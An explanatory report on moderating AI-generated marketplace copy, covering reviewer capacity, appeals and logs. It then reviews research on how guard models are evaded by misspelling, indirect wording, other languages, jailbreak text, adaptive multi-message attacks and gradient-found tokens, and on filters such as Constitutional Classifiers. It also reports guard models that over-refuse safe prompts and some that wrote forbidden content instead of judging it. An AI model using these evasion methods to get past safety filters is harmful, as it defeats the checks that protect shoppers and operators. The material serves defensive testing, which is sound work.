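The number of reviewers limits how many cases an operator can refer to them. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) models this limit for social media. In simplified form:

Share reviewed = reviewers × items per hour × hours ÷ total items

A reviewer who handles 60 requests an hour gets through 480 in an eight-hour day. If the million requests in the earlier example arrived each day, reviewing all 14,700 flagged ones would take 31 people. Ten people could review only 4,800, or 33%, and the queue would grow by 9,900 a day. The operator would have to hire more people, flag fewer requests or decide more of them automatically.

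The operator also has to decide whether to publish a listing while it waits for review. An honest merchant loses sales if the operator holds the listing back, but publishing it may expose shoppers to a false claim for days.

*Understanding Suggested Edits in Stack Overflow* (2026) proposes using a model to predict how likely reviewers are to reject a user's edit on the programming question-and-answer site. Reviewers would see the riskiest edits first, and the site could automatically accept low-risk ones after a waiting period. The researchers consider thresholds between 0.40 and 0.60 practical. A lower threshold catches more bad edits but saves reviewers less work. A marketplace could similarly publish a low-risk listing after an hour unless someone objected.

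The order of the review queue matters when staff can't finish it. The model of hate speech moderation ranks posts by their hatefulness score and the logarithm of the attention they receive. Without the logarithm, a few viral posts would push more hateful ones with smaller audiences down the queue. A listing with a million views has 1,000 times the audience of one with 1,000 views, but the logarithm of its views is only twice as large. A shop could similarly rank listings by the logarithm of their expected views and the probability and severity of a violation.

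High scores also need some human checking. In the same study, an average of 38% across languages of the 0.5% of posts with the highest hatefulness scores were offensive but did not target a protected group, so they did not count as hate speech. If a shop's filter had a similar weakness, it would automatically block many permitted listings, and raising the threshold might not help much.

### When reviewers disagree

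Reviewers make mistakes too. When Liu and colleagues rechecked decisions on Amazon's advertising copy, 29% of the human rejections turned out to be wrong.

Reviewer errors reduce the value of referring a request to a person. In the earlier example with $1 reviews, it was worth referring requests with probabilities between 0.05 and 0.80. If reviewers get 10% of both permitted and forbidden requests wrong, this range shrinks to roughly 0.08 to 0.54. Outside that range, an automatic decision costs less on average.

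An operator can measure consistency by giving two people the same cases. The share on which they agree can be misleading, because they would agree on some by chance. Cohen's kappa is a common statistic that corrects for this:

Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two reviewers each label 32% of flagged requests as forbidden. If they chose at random at that rate, they would agree 56% of the time (0.32² + 0.68²). If they agree on 85% of requests, kappa is about 0.66, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

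A high kappa doesn't prove that the reviewers are right, since both may misunderstand the policy in the same way. The operator can check for this by mixing in cases that a lawyer or senior reviewer has already decided.

Reviewers sometimes disagree because the policy doesn't cover a case clearly. One reviewer may treat "calming" on a capsule as a health claim, while another treats it as an opinion. A third reviewer could break the tie, but the same disagreement would arise over the next capsule. Adding the decision to the policy as an example would help the staff and the guard model. Disguised claims are likely to cause more disagreement, because reviewers have to judge what a shopper would understand from them.

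### Appeals

Appeals provide some of the few public figures on wrongful blocking. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to let users contest moderation decisions, and the largest platforms report the results. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* analyses their reports for the second half of 2025.

| Service | Complaints | Decisions reversed, fully or partly |
|---|---|---|
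| Shein | 514,510 | 93.5% |
| Google Shopping | 2,259,329 | 90.3% |
| Amazon | 427,067 | 67.1% |
| All large platforms that reported outcomes | 45.3 million | 39.1% |

The companies supplied these figures themselves and may define a complaint differently. The figures cover all kinds of moderation, so they don't show how often platforms wrongly block AI-written copy.

A reversal rate also differs from a false positive rate. In the earlier example, the filter wrongly blocked 9,950 requests and correctly blocked 4,750. Suppose 5% of the wrongly blocked users appeal, but only 1% of the correctly blocked users do, because they know they broke the rules. If staff decide every appeal correctly, they will reverse about 91% of the appealed blocks. Yet only 68% of all the blocks were wrong, and the filter's false positive rate was 1%. A fairly accurate filter could therefore produce a reversal rate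 like Google Shopping's.

Some reversals may also follow new evidence. If a merchant sends an organic certificate after the platform removes a listing, the platform can restore the listing even though the removal was reasonable. Still, a marketplace that reverses nine in ten of the removals that merchants appeal could probably avoid many of those reversals by asking for documents before it removes listings.

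The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed. Users who lose an appeal can go to an independent dispute body, but few do. Maynard counted 7,770 decisions by these bodies in the second half of 2025. Of these, 85.5% went against the platform, possibly because people take only their strongest cases that far.

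To appeal effectively, a merchant needs to know what was wrong with the listing. In July 2026, a German regulator found that eBay had not sufficiently explained its decisions to remove listings or suspend accounts, according to Shopifreaks' *German regulator finds eBay violated the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). In the Chinese refund study, platforms tended to favour customers and restricted merchants' appeals, and only high-value cases had a chance of success.

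AI can also help with appeals. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (2026) describes a system that an e-commerce company has used on seller appeals since January 2026. Human checkers decided the first 136 cases, reinstating 48 sellers, rejecting 87 and asking one for more information. The system's recommendations matched their decisions in 132 cases (97.1%). It never recommended reinstating a seller whom the checkers kept blocked. In the four cases that differed, it recommended rejecting one seller whom the checkers reinstated and requesting more information from three whose appeals they rejected.

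The human reviewers sometimes had evidence that the system lacked. They resolved some of the disputed cases by using internal tools or having someone check the stock in a warehouse. Asking for more information is sensible when evidence is missing, and would suit an appeal about an organic certificate. But 136 cases are too few to rule out rare mistakes. Even with no wrongful reinstatements among 87 rejected sellers, the true rate of such mistakes could plausibly be as high as 3% or 4%.

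### Logs and corrections

To investigate an appeal, staff need to know what the filter checked and which rules applied at the time. A useful log contains the prompt, the output, the product record, the policy version, the scores, the threshold and the final decision. Alibaba Cloud lets an operator give a prompt and its reply the same ID, which helps staff tell whether the merchant or the model introduced a claim.

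Staff can also use saved scores to estimate the effect of a new threshold before adopting it. Before raising it from 0.2 to 0.3, for example, they can count how many of last month's blocked requests would have passed, then review a sample of those requests to estimate how many broke the rules.

When staff correct a decision, the operator can use the correction to narrow a keyword rule or retrain a guard model. If a rule for "tea" and "insomnia" keeps blocking truthful warnings, staff can narrow it within minutes. Retraining takes longer, but the model may learn to handle similar sentences that nobody has listed. The operator should keep some corrected cases out of the training data to test the new model.

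Training the filter only on appeals would gradually make it too permissive, because merchants appeal wrong blocks but nobody appeals when a false claim gets through. The training data would contain many examples of content the filter should have allowed and few of content it should have blocked.

A random sample of allowed requests would correct this imbalance, but only slowly. In the earlier example, 250 of the 985,300 allowed requests should have been blocked, so staff would have to read almost 4,000 on average to find one. They could find more by checking requests that scored just below the threshold and listings that buyers had complained about, while keeping some random checks to catch those that scored far below it.

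Retraining can also change what a score means. If a new model scores truthful warnings at 0.1 instead of 0.4 but also lowers its scores for real health claims, the old threshold will miss more of those claims. So the operator has to check the calibration and set the thresholds again whenever it replaces the model.

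## How well filters hold up when prompts are reworded

Operators choose thresholds based on past requests, but a merchant whose request is refused can reword it. Adversarial rewording means rephrasing a forbidden request, while keeping its aim, so that a filter misses it. In one test of 15 models, indirect wording raised the average share of forbidden prompts missed from 7% to 30%.

Research on this problem concentrates on dangers such as weapons, malware and corporate espionage. The evaluations below don't give separate results for fake reviews or false advertising, so they are better evidence of how filters fail than of how often a shop's filter would fail.

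### Why rewording works

A guard model learns which word patterns tend to go with which verdicts in its training examples. For example, "insomnia" close to "tea" often signals a forbidden claim. But a merchant can word the same request in many ways, and the training set contains only some of them. If a new wording lacks the familiar patterns, the score can drop below the threshold even though a person would recognise the request at once.

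The same weakness affects harmless text. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) gives an example with two polite refusals from a chatbot. A guard model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98, but it gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" 0.41, which counts as unsafe, presumably because the second refusal contains the word "unsafe".

Researchers have tested four broad kinds of change:

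- **Spelling:** the words stay the same but some characters change.
- **Indirect wording:** euphemism or ambiguity replaces the plain request.
- **Language:** the user asks in a language that the training data covers poorly.
- **Added context:** other text surrounds the request, such as a story or a professional reason for asking.

Text normalisation can undo some spelling changes, but it does little about the others.

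Even ordinary paraphrasing can change a filter's verdict. Pinneri and Louizos had a language model paraphrase chatbot answers, removed paraphrases that seemed to change the meaning, and tested the rest on six guard models from Meta, IBM and Google. When a guard had confidently rated the original answer unsafe, it rated at least one paraphrase safe in 36% to 75% of cases, depending on the guard. When it had confidently rated the original safe, it rated at least one paraphrase unsafe in less than 1% of cases. Most of the errors were the kind that could let unsafe answers through, although the figures for unsafe answers may come from few examples, and some paraphrases may really have been milder than the original.

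### Fifteen guard models and 200 prompts

Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, tested 13 guard models and two set-ups of a general-purpose model, Mistral 7B. They altered 100 plainly unsafe and 100 safe English prompts, writing the indirect versions by hand because automatic methods often changed the meaning.

The table shows the share of unsafe prompts that three of the guards missed. In the rows marked with an asterisk, the researchers tried several variants of each prompt and counted a miss if any of them got through.

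| Change to the prompt | Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | ShieldGemma, 9 billion | Granite Guardian 3.1, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 28% | 1% |
| Typing errors* | 20% | 48% | 5% |
| Other altered spellings* | 32% | 64% | 4% |
| Indirect wording | 32% | 49% | 6% |
| Jailbreak text copied from public forums* | 100% | 100% | 1% |

IBM's Granite Guardian looks far more robust than the others, but it also flags many safe prompts when they are misspelled. It flagged 1% of safe prompts when the spelling was correct, between 10% and 27% when each keyword had one typing error, and 92% with one of the other altered spellings. It seems to have learned to treat odd spelling itself as a sign of danger. A shop that used such a filter would block many honest merchants who type quickly or write in a second language.

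MD-Judge, an academic guard model, shows the same trade-off with the forum text. It missed none of the unsafe prompts but flagged 89% of the safe ones. Bassani and Sanchez caution that some of the forum text may itself be harmful, so some of those flags may not be mistakes.

The researchers also tested whether guards that resisted one published attack would resist a reworded version. The attack places a request inside a fictional scene. The original version got 2% of unsafe prompts past Granite Guardian 3.1, even when the researchers counted the most successful scene for each prompt. When they reworded the attack but kept its logic, 52% got through. The guard's training data probably included the original attack or something close to it.

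With only 100 prompts, a difference of a few points means little. Bassani and Sanchez also point out that their prompts were extreme, so a good result doesn't guarantee the same on subtler ones. A request for a misleading tea description is much subtler than anything in their set.

### Public prompts and new ones

Developers of guard models can download the best-known test prompts, so a high score may partly reflect a model's earlier exposure to them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell the most, from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones.

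However, about 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with only 10 of the new ones, so a filter that lets almost everything through would score much better on the public set without recognising any attacks. Young's totals are detailed enough to estimate recall separately, within a range that depends on how each model handled the 10 harmless new prompts.

| Model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Estimated recall, public | Estimated recall, new |
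|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard, 7 billion | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2, 5 billion | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The drop is real and very large for Qwen3Guard and WildGuard. Llama Guard 3's apparent loss of 26 points comes almost entirely from the harmless prompts, since it caught only about a fifth of the attacks in either set. Young recommends choosing guards by how well they generalise. Granite Guardian 3.2 ranks first by that standard, but it caught only about half of the attacks, old or new, and flagged about a third of the harmless prompts.

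It is unclear why the stronger models did so much worse on the new prompts. They may have been trained on the public ones, or the new prompts may be harder. Young wrote them to sound like legitimate professional work and to avoid openly harmful terms. The models did worst on 28 prompts framed as ordinary corporate business, where 97% of their answers were wrong. That is worrying for a marketplace, where nearly everything a merchant types sounds like ordinary business.

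Young also varied the instructions that tell each guard how to give its verdict. Qwen3Guard's accuracy changed by only one point across seven versions, which he takes as a sign of "true semantic understanding". That interpretation is hard to reconcile with the guard's recall on the new prompts. A guard's accuracy can stay stable when its instructions are reworded and still depend heavily on how a request is worded.

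Two guard models sometimes wrote the requested content instead of judging the request. NVIDIA's Nemotron guard did this in 13.6% of its responses and Granite Guardian 3.2 in 11.1%. An operator's software should treat anything other than a valid verdict as a failed check and never show the guard's text to the user.

### Fixed tests and adaptive testers

Young's test used only prompts that existed before it began. A merchant who wants fake reviews, however, can try a different prompt after each refusal and needs to succeed only once.

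Suppose a filter misses a fraction m of reworded requests and someone makes k independent attempts. The chance that at least one gets through is:

1 − (1 − m)^k

If a filter misses 10% of harmful prompts and each rewording is an independent attempt, the chance that at least one gets through is 41% after five attempts and 88% after 20. A fixed test measures only the miss rate per attempt, so a figure such as "blocks 90%" or JoySafety's 95% interception rate can make a filter sound much safer than it is.

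Bassani and Sanchez combined each of 100 unsafe prompts with 84 pieces of jailbreak text from public forums. Llama Guard 3 missed only 10% of these combinations, but every prompt got past it with at least one of the 84 texts. If each attempt had independently had a 10% chance of success, the expected share of prompts getting through at least once would have been almost the same, at 99.99%. Assuming independence is too pessimistic when the attempts resemble one another, since a filter that recognises one will probably recognise the rest.

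An adaptive tester can also learn from the filter's answers. Wang and colleagues' review of jailbreak filters covered nine attacks, two of which spread a request over several messages. One used a fixed set of 600 prompts, and the other adapted to the replies it received. The table shows how often each attack got harmful output from Llama 3, an open model from Meta, when the guard could read both sides of the conversation.

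| Guard | Fixed prompts | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.7% | 91.0% |
| Llama Guard | 22.3% | 96.0% |
| WildGuard | 14.8% | 95.0% |
| GuardReasoner | 10.7% | 95.0% |

GuardReasoner, which reasons before it gives a verdict, stopped about half of the fixed attacks that would otherwise have worked. None of the three guards helped against the adaptive attack. Adaptation doesn't explain the whole gap, because the two attacks are different and the adaptive one was far more effective even against the unguarded model. Still, anyone who had run only the fixed test would have greatly overestimated GuardReasoner.

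The strongest adaptive attacks use the guard model's internal calculations to search for text that changes its classification. Bassani and Sanchez report that a single token found this way made the guards misclassify text 44.5% of the time on average. A merchant using a marketplace's tool sees only whether it refused, which makes the search much harder. But if the operator uses a guard that anyone can download, an attacker can study a private copy first.

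### Other languages

A guard may miss a harmful request because of the language it is written in. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Meta's Prompt Guard caught all 1,000 jailbreak prompts collected from the internet but let through all 315 harmful prompts in Bengali. WildGuard, given only the prompt, missed 3% of the jailbreak prompts and 80% of the Bengali ones.

With no guard, only 4.4% of those Bengali prompts produced harmful output, because Llama 3 itself usually declined them or gave a poor answer. Adding Prompt Guard left that figure unchanged. A filter can therefore miss many prompts in another language while the whole system still produces little harmful output, and the filter may add nothing to the model's own refusals.

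Other tests of guard models also find weaker results outside English. In *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a test for African languages, every family of models scored highest in English. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reached an F1 score of 97% in English, but the paper warns that this is a misleading guide to its performance in languages with less training data. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) compares guards' verdicts on chatbot answers with human labels, using 50 harmful prompts per language. Qwen's guard matched the human labels on all 50 in Korean but on only 35 in Swahili.

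Part of the reason may be how developers make the training data. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), multilingual guards depend heavily on machine translations of English examples. A translated example won't contain the euphemisms that native speakers use.

Filters can also be too strict with languages other than English. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes training data built to remove a shortcut in which non-Latin script alone raises the score for unsafe content. A filter with that fault would wrongly flag more Chinese and Arabic product listings, regardless of their content.

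Chatbots' own refusals are less consistent across languages. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected 1.9 million responses to the same 315 prompts in ten languages, using 61 configurations of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek models. GPT models often failed most in Swahili or Javanese, as earlier research would suggest. But 22 configurations, including all of those for Grok and DeepSeek, failed most often in English. Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of English prompts and 12.3% of Bengali ones, and the researchers found that it had rarely misunderstood the Bengali. The 61 configurations come from only 16 underlying models, so the count of 22 overstates how widespread this reversal is.

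To work out where the failures came from, they borrowed a method that exam designers use to compare questions:

P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

Here θ is the model's general tendency to respond safely, and δ adjusts it for the language. Difficulty has three terms, where β is how hard the prompt is in English, γ is how hard the language is overall, and τ is any extra difficulty of that prompt in that language. The function σ turns the difference between the adjusted tendency and the total difficulty into a probability, and α sets how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

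Large values of τ clustered in categories of physical harm, such as theft and weapons. For a shop, the fact that τ exists matters more than which categories it affects most. A filter could have similar average recall in German and Thai, yet miss most insomnia claims in one of them. An operator would find this only by testing each important rule in each language.

The researchers also found that answers were less consistent in languages with less training data. The same prompt was more likely to be refused on one attempt and answered on another, so repeating a request may get an answer without rewording.

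### Documents added by the shop's own software

Shopping assistants often look up product pages or articles and add them to the shopper's question before the model replies. If the filter reads the combined text, the additions can change its decision even when nobody is trying to evade it.

*RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether adding harmless text to a prompt changes a guard model's verdict. The study used 6,795 harmful queries and five guards (three versions of Llama Guard and two of OpenAI's gpt-oss models). Each guard judged every query alone and then with five harmless Wikipedia passages. The passages changed 10.9% of verdicts on average, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. When the guards judged replies, the passages changed 8.4% of verdicts. People examined 150 of those changes and found that 64% were for the worse.

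A single added passage caused most of the changes in the guards' verdicts, and adding more made little difference. Random passages changed verdicts too, though relevant ones tended to change somewhat more. Neither giving the gpt-oss models more time to reason nor telling guards about the added documents helped much.

The guards' ranking also depended on the task. Among the three Llama Guards, version 4 was the least stable when judging queries but the most stable when judging replies. An operator should therefore test a guard on the task it will be used for.

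An input filter can avoid the problem by checking the shopper's question before the software adds anything to it. Output review is harder because checking facts requires the product record. The operator could give the policy check only the question and reply, and use the record in a separate factual check.

### Training on reworded examples

The obvious remedy is to show the guard many versions of the same text during training. Pinneri and Louizos did this without any new human labels. For each set of n paraphrases, they chose one target score, p̂, and trained the guard to bring every paraphrase's score, pᵢ, closer to it:

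Loss = (1/n) × Σ |pᵢ − p̂|

Using the paraphrases' average score as the target made the guards very consistent, but partly because they rated nearly everything safe, and their accuracy fell. A better method based the target on the spread of scores. If most paraphrases scored low and a few scored much higher, it set the target near the low group, on the assumption that the few high scores were mistakes.

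This training reduced reversals for Llama Guard 3 from 44.5% to 24.7% and raised its accuracy on a separate safety test from 72.5% to 74.5%, without slowing it down. The reversal figures are averages over three groups of answers (those the guard had rated unsafe, doubtful and safe), so they aren't shares of all answers.

The benefit was less reliable for styles that the training hadn't included, such as legal language. In these styles, Llama Guard 3 reversed 37% of its unsafe verdicts, down from 58%, but 10% of its safe ones, up from 6%. Granite Guardian's reversals of safe verdicts rose from 19% to 27%. Pinneri and Louizos present these results as evidence that the training generalises, which seems too favourable a reading.

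A shop could apply the same method to its own rules. It would need harmless examples with the same spelling errors and indirect phrases as the forbidden ones. Otherwise, the guard might learn to treat unusual writing as suspicious, as Granite Guardian seems to have done.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic developed the most heavily tested defence against rewording. It targets requests for help with weapons, so its results can't be assumed to hold for advertising, but its methods could work there.

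Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They began with a written list of forbidden and permitted subjects, much like a filter policy. They had language models generate training examples from the list, paraphrase and translate them, and add known jailbreak techniques. One classifier checked the prompt and another checked the reply as Claude generated it.

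Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype filtering system, with rewards of up to $15,000. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody found a method that got detailed answers to all ten target questions, but the prototype also refused far too many harmless requests. In automated tests using attacks held back from training, a later version refused more than 95%, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised refusals in ordinary use by only 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that one participant in a later public contest did find a method that worked across the questions.

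Further testing exposed a weakness in checking prompts and replies separately. Some attacks spread a request through harmless-looking text, and others led Claude to reply in substitute terms that made sense only to someone who had read the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built an "exchange classifier", which judges each reply together with the conversation that led to it. They later added a probe, a simple classifier that reads Claude's activations, the numbers the model computes while writing its reply. Because Claude computes these anyway, the probe requires almost no extra computation.

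| System | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts | Cost of the safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and reply | 13 | 695,000 | 100% |
| One exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% |
| Probe first, then probe and exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% |

The final system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic during a month-long trial. Anthropic estimates that it would add about 1% to the cost of running one of its larger models.

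The drop in weaknesses is encouraging but based on very few discoveries. If the exchange classifier were no better than the separate ones, testers would be expected to find about four weaknesses in 226,000 attempts, with about a one-in-five chance of finding two or fewer. The cost savings are much more certain. Specialists outside the reward programme also broke an intermediate version that lacked the probe, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

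A "serious weakness" here means a method that got more than five of the target questions answered, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, but someone who wants a fake review needs only one paragraph. Some ways of disguising a request also make the model less capable. Claude's score on a test of advanced science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one disguise and to 32% with another. This loss helps protect against the model being used to make weapons, where an error can ruin the result, but writing a fake kettle review takes so little skill that the loss would hardly matter.

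A marketplace that rents its language model usually can't read the model's activations, so it can't use a probe unless the supplier provides one. It can judge the reply together with the prompt whichever model it uses.

### Reading whole conversations and limiting attempts

Reading the whole conversation, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does, helps a filter catch requests that a user spreads over several messages. It also means more text to process and a longer wait. The extra text can make a guard less reliable, as the Wikipedia passages did. Wang and colleagues' adaptive attack beat all three guards that read the conversation, so this check isn't enough on its own to stop persistent users.

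Limiting the number of attempts reduces k in the formula instead of m. If each new wording has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 64% after 20 attempts but only 23% after five. The limit doesn't improve the filter, but it works just as well against wordings nobody has thought of.

A strict limit on repeated attempts would lock out many honest merchants, because people whose requests the filter wrongly refused also try again with different wording. In the earlier example of a million requests, two thirds of the blocked ones were legitimate. The operator could count only repeated attempts at the same kind of severe violation, such as invented reviews, and have a person review the account when it reaches the limit. The operator also has to count attempts by business where it can, or a merchant with 20 shops gets 20 times as many attempts.

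### When both layers miss the same request

Suppose the input filter and output review each miss 10% of forbidden requests. As with a filter and the model's own refusals, only 1% get through if the errors are independent, but more do if they overlap. In general:

Share that gets through = share the input filter misses × share of those that output review also misses

If output review misses half of what the input filter missed, 5% of forbidden requests get through (0.10 × 0.50), five times the 1% in the other case. The table shows both cases for 1,000 forbidden requests, assuming that both layers judge every request.

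| | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both layers catch it | 810 | 850 |
| Only the input filter catches it | 90 | 50 |
| Only output review catches it | 90 | 50 |
| Neither catches it | 10 | 50 |

Each layer has 90% recall in both columns, so testing the layers separately would not reveal the difference. Improving output review may not help. If developers halved its misses by fixing only the 50 that the input filter already catches, the same 50 requests would still get through.

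Wang and colleagues' results suggest that a model and its guard often fail on the same prompts. On average over their nine attacks, Llama 3 alone produced harmful output 23.7% of the time, and GuardReasoner missed 28.0% of the prompts. If these errors were independent, about 6.6% of prompts would get past both. The actual figure was 13.5%, about twice as high. Most of the difference arises because attacks spread over several messages tended to get past both the model and the guard, while simpler ones often got past neither.

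The guard reduced harmful output more when the model was weaker. Vicuna, an older open model, produced harmful output 64.9% of the time without a guard and 15.6% of the time with GuardReasoner, almost as low as Llama 3's rate with the same guard.

Layers overlap less when they work from different information. Cunningham and colleagues compared classifiers' scores on about 7,000 attempts to break Claude's safeguards. The probe's scores correlated less with an external classifier's than two external classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with one external classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two external ones, although all three were trained on similar examples.

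For a shop, the product record is probably the best source of information beyond the text itself. If a merchant gets the word "organic" into a description by asking indirectly, comparing the description with the record will still show that the certificate is missing, however the request was phrased. Invented reviews may have no record to contradict them, so purchase history and account type may be more useful for catching them than a second language model.

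### Testing a shop's own filter

An operator can measure these weaknesses by testing its filter on requests that its own rules forbid. EVADE-Bench, which tests disguised claims in product listings, is closer to a shop's needs than the weapons tests, but it covers finished listings more than prompts. The operator could start with perhaps 100 forbidden requests for each important rule and ask staff who know the products to reword them in every language the shop supports. The staff should also reword permitted requests in the same ways, so that a filter can't score well just by blocking unusual writing.

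Test results are more useful when reported by request as well as by wording. If staff write ten versions of each of 100 requests and the filter misses 50 of the 1,000 versions, its recall is 95%. Those 50 misses could all come from five requests, or each could come from a different one. In the second case, someone who tried all ten versions could get half of the requests past the filter.

A second group of testers should then try to get past the live filter, seeing only what a merchant would see and with the same limit on attempts. Prompts that pass the input filter should go on to output review, so that the operator can measure the overlap between the two layers directly. The operator can add the successful wordings to the training data afterwards, but will then need new ones for the next test.

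## Detecting disguised claims in product listings

A merchant who disguises a claim wants the published listing to pass review while shoppers still understand the forbidden promise. This differs from rewording a prompt, which is an attempt to get forbidden text out of a writing tool. For example, the line "She nods off before she finishes her cup" suggests that a tea helps people sleep, but it contains no medical term. Other disguises rely on misspellings, slang, emojis, or blurred or cropped pictures. Merchants can produce all of these without an AI tool, in which case only output review can catch the claim.

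Shoppers have to understand the claim, so a merchant can disguise it only so much. *Yuvion LLM* (2026), a paper from Alibaba's security laboratory, builds this limit into its test. Software rewrites forbidden messages in five areas, including advertising and fraud, and the researchers calculate:

Combined score = share of rewrites that get past the model × score for how much meaning survives

A rewrite that people can no longer read scores zero. If 60% of rewrites get past a model but keep only half of their meaning, the combined score is 30%. A lower score is better for the model, and Alibaba's own 32-billion-parameter model scored about 21%.

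A reviewer often can't detect a disguised claim by checking the product record, because the record contains no fact to compare with something such as a line about a woman nodding off. The reviewer has to decide what an ordinary shopper would take the line to mean, and then whether a rule forbids that meaning.

The rules can draw fine distinctions. *E-VAds* (2026), a test based on short videos from Taobao, treats "best-in-class" as ordinary sales talk but "best" as a violation of advertising law. Its rules also forbid promises that defy science, such as losing 20 pounds instantly by wearing a product. A keyword filter for "best" would wrongly flag "best-in-class" and miss the weight-loss promise.

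### The EVADE benchmark

*EVADE* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes EVADE-Bench, the main public test of disguised claims. The team, which includes researchers from Alibaba and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, presented it at SIGIR 2026. They collected 25,380 texts and 48,000 images from Chinese marketplaces and kept 2,833 texts and 13,961 images. EVADE-Bench tests whether a listing makes a forbidden claim, regardless of who or what produced it, whereas AIGuard tests for faults in generated pictures.

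| Product category | Texts | Images | Length of the rules, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body shaping | 202 | 2,134 | 614 |
| Women's health | 211 | 1,295 | 652 |
| Height growth | 553 | 3,424 | 953 |
| Men's health | 652 | 1,738 | 1,123 |
| Weight loss | 442 | 1,203 | 1,364 |
| Health supplements | 773 | 4,167 | 3,379 |

Legal experts helped the team write rules for each category, based on Chinese advertising law and platform norms. Annotators then labelled each item with the rules it broke, or with "no violation". To find mistakes, the team compared these labels with the answers of three AI models for text and three for images. Professional annotators rechecked the disagreements in two more rounds, using the models' answers as a reference. This probably corrected some careless labels, but it could also have biased the labels towards the answers of these six models, which were all among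 the 26 that the team later tested.

The team grouped similar items and sampled from each group, so that the test wouldn't consist of hundreds of near-identical advertisements. All the items come from product categories where deceptive claims are especially common, so the scores don't estimate how often a model would be right across a whole shop. Suppose 80% of a shop's listings are easy to judge, and a model gets all of those right but only half of the rest. Its accuracy would be 90% across the shop, but 50% on a test of only the difficult listings.

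### Full and partial accuracy

A listing can break several rules at once, so EVADE-Bench has two measures. For N listings, let Cᵢ be the set of labels the model chooses for listing i, and Gᵢ the set the experts chose:

Full accuracy = (1/N) × Σ 1[Cᵢ = Gᵢ]

Partial accuracy = (1/N) × Σ 1[Cᵢ and Gᵢ share at least one label]

The expression 1[...] equals 1 if the condition is true and 0 otherwise. Suppose a listing for a children's supplement breaks two rules, one against promising extra height and one against claiming a medical effect. These are some possible answers, with invented labels:

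| Model's answer | Partial accuracy | Full accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Height promise, medical effect | 1 | 1 |
| Height promise | 1 | 0 |
| Height promise, medical effect, false endorsement | 1 | 0 |
| False endorsement | 0 | 0 |
| No violation | 0 | 0 |

A model that gave these five answers to five such listings would have a partial accuracy of 60% and a full accuracy of 20%. Partial accuracy is easy to inflate, because a model that chose every label for every listing would score 100%.

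Neither measure is the same as recall. The shop would block the listing for the wrong reason if the model answers "false endorsement", but would publish it if the model answers "no violation". Both answers score zero, although the second does far more harm to shoppers. A shop that only needs to know whether to block a listing might get better results than these scores suggest, but a merchant who received the wrong reason would have trouble correcting the listing.

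### Results on the 26 models

The team tested 14 models on texts and 12 on images. In the first task, each model received only the rules for the product's category. In the second, it received one merged set of rules for all six categories. The table shows some of the results, using the version of the merged rules without worked examples.

| Model | Input | One category: partial | One category: full | Merged rules: partial | Merged rules: full |
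|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Text | 54.6% | 25.5% | 58.3% | 49.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | Text | 52.7% | 31.6% | 59.2% | 53.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Text | 38.5% | 27.2% | 51.7% | 49.5% |
| GPT-4o | Images | 58.5% | 27.0% | 64.1% | 58.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Images | 58.8% | 23.4% | 64.6% | 56.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Images | 52.4% | 22.1% | 70.6% | 54.5% |

On texts with one category's rules, DeepSeek-R1 had the best partial accuracy (54.6%), and GPT-4.1 had the best full accuracy, choosing exactly the right labels for 31.6% of the texts. For another 21%, GPT-4.1 chose at least one correct label but not the exact set.

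Xu and colleagues let three Qwen3 models reason before answering in the one-category task, but this made little difference. No score changed by more than 1.5 points, and the 32-billion-parameter model did slightly worse.

### Why merging the rules raised scores

The rules for some categories, such as weight loss and health supplements, overlapped, so the team merged them into a single set of 26 labels. A model then had to choose from 26 labels instead of about five, and the prompt grew from about 1,000 tokens to 7,000, but nearly every score rose. The small Qwen2.5 model matched the full accuracy of DeepSeek-R1, which has almost 100 times as many parameters.

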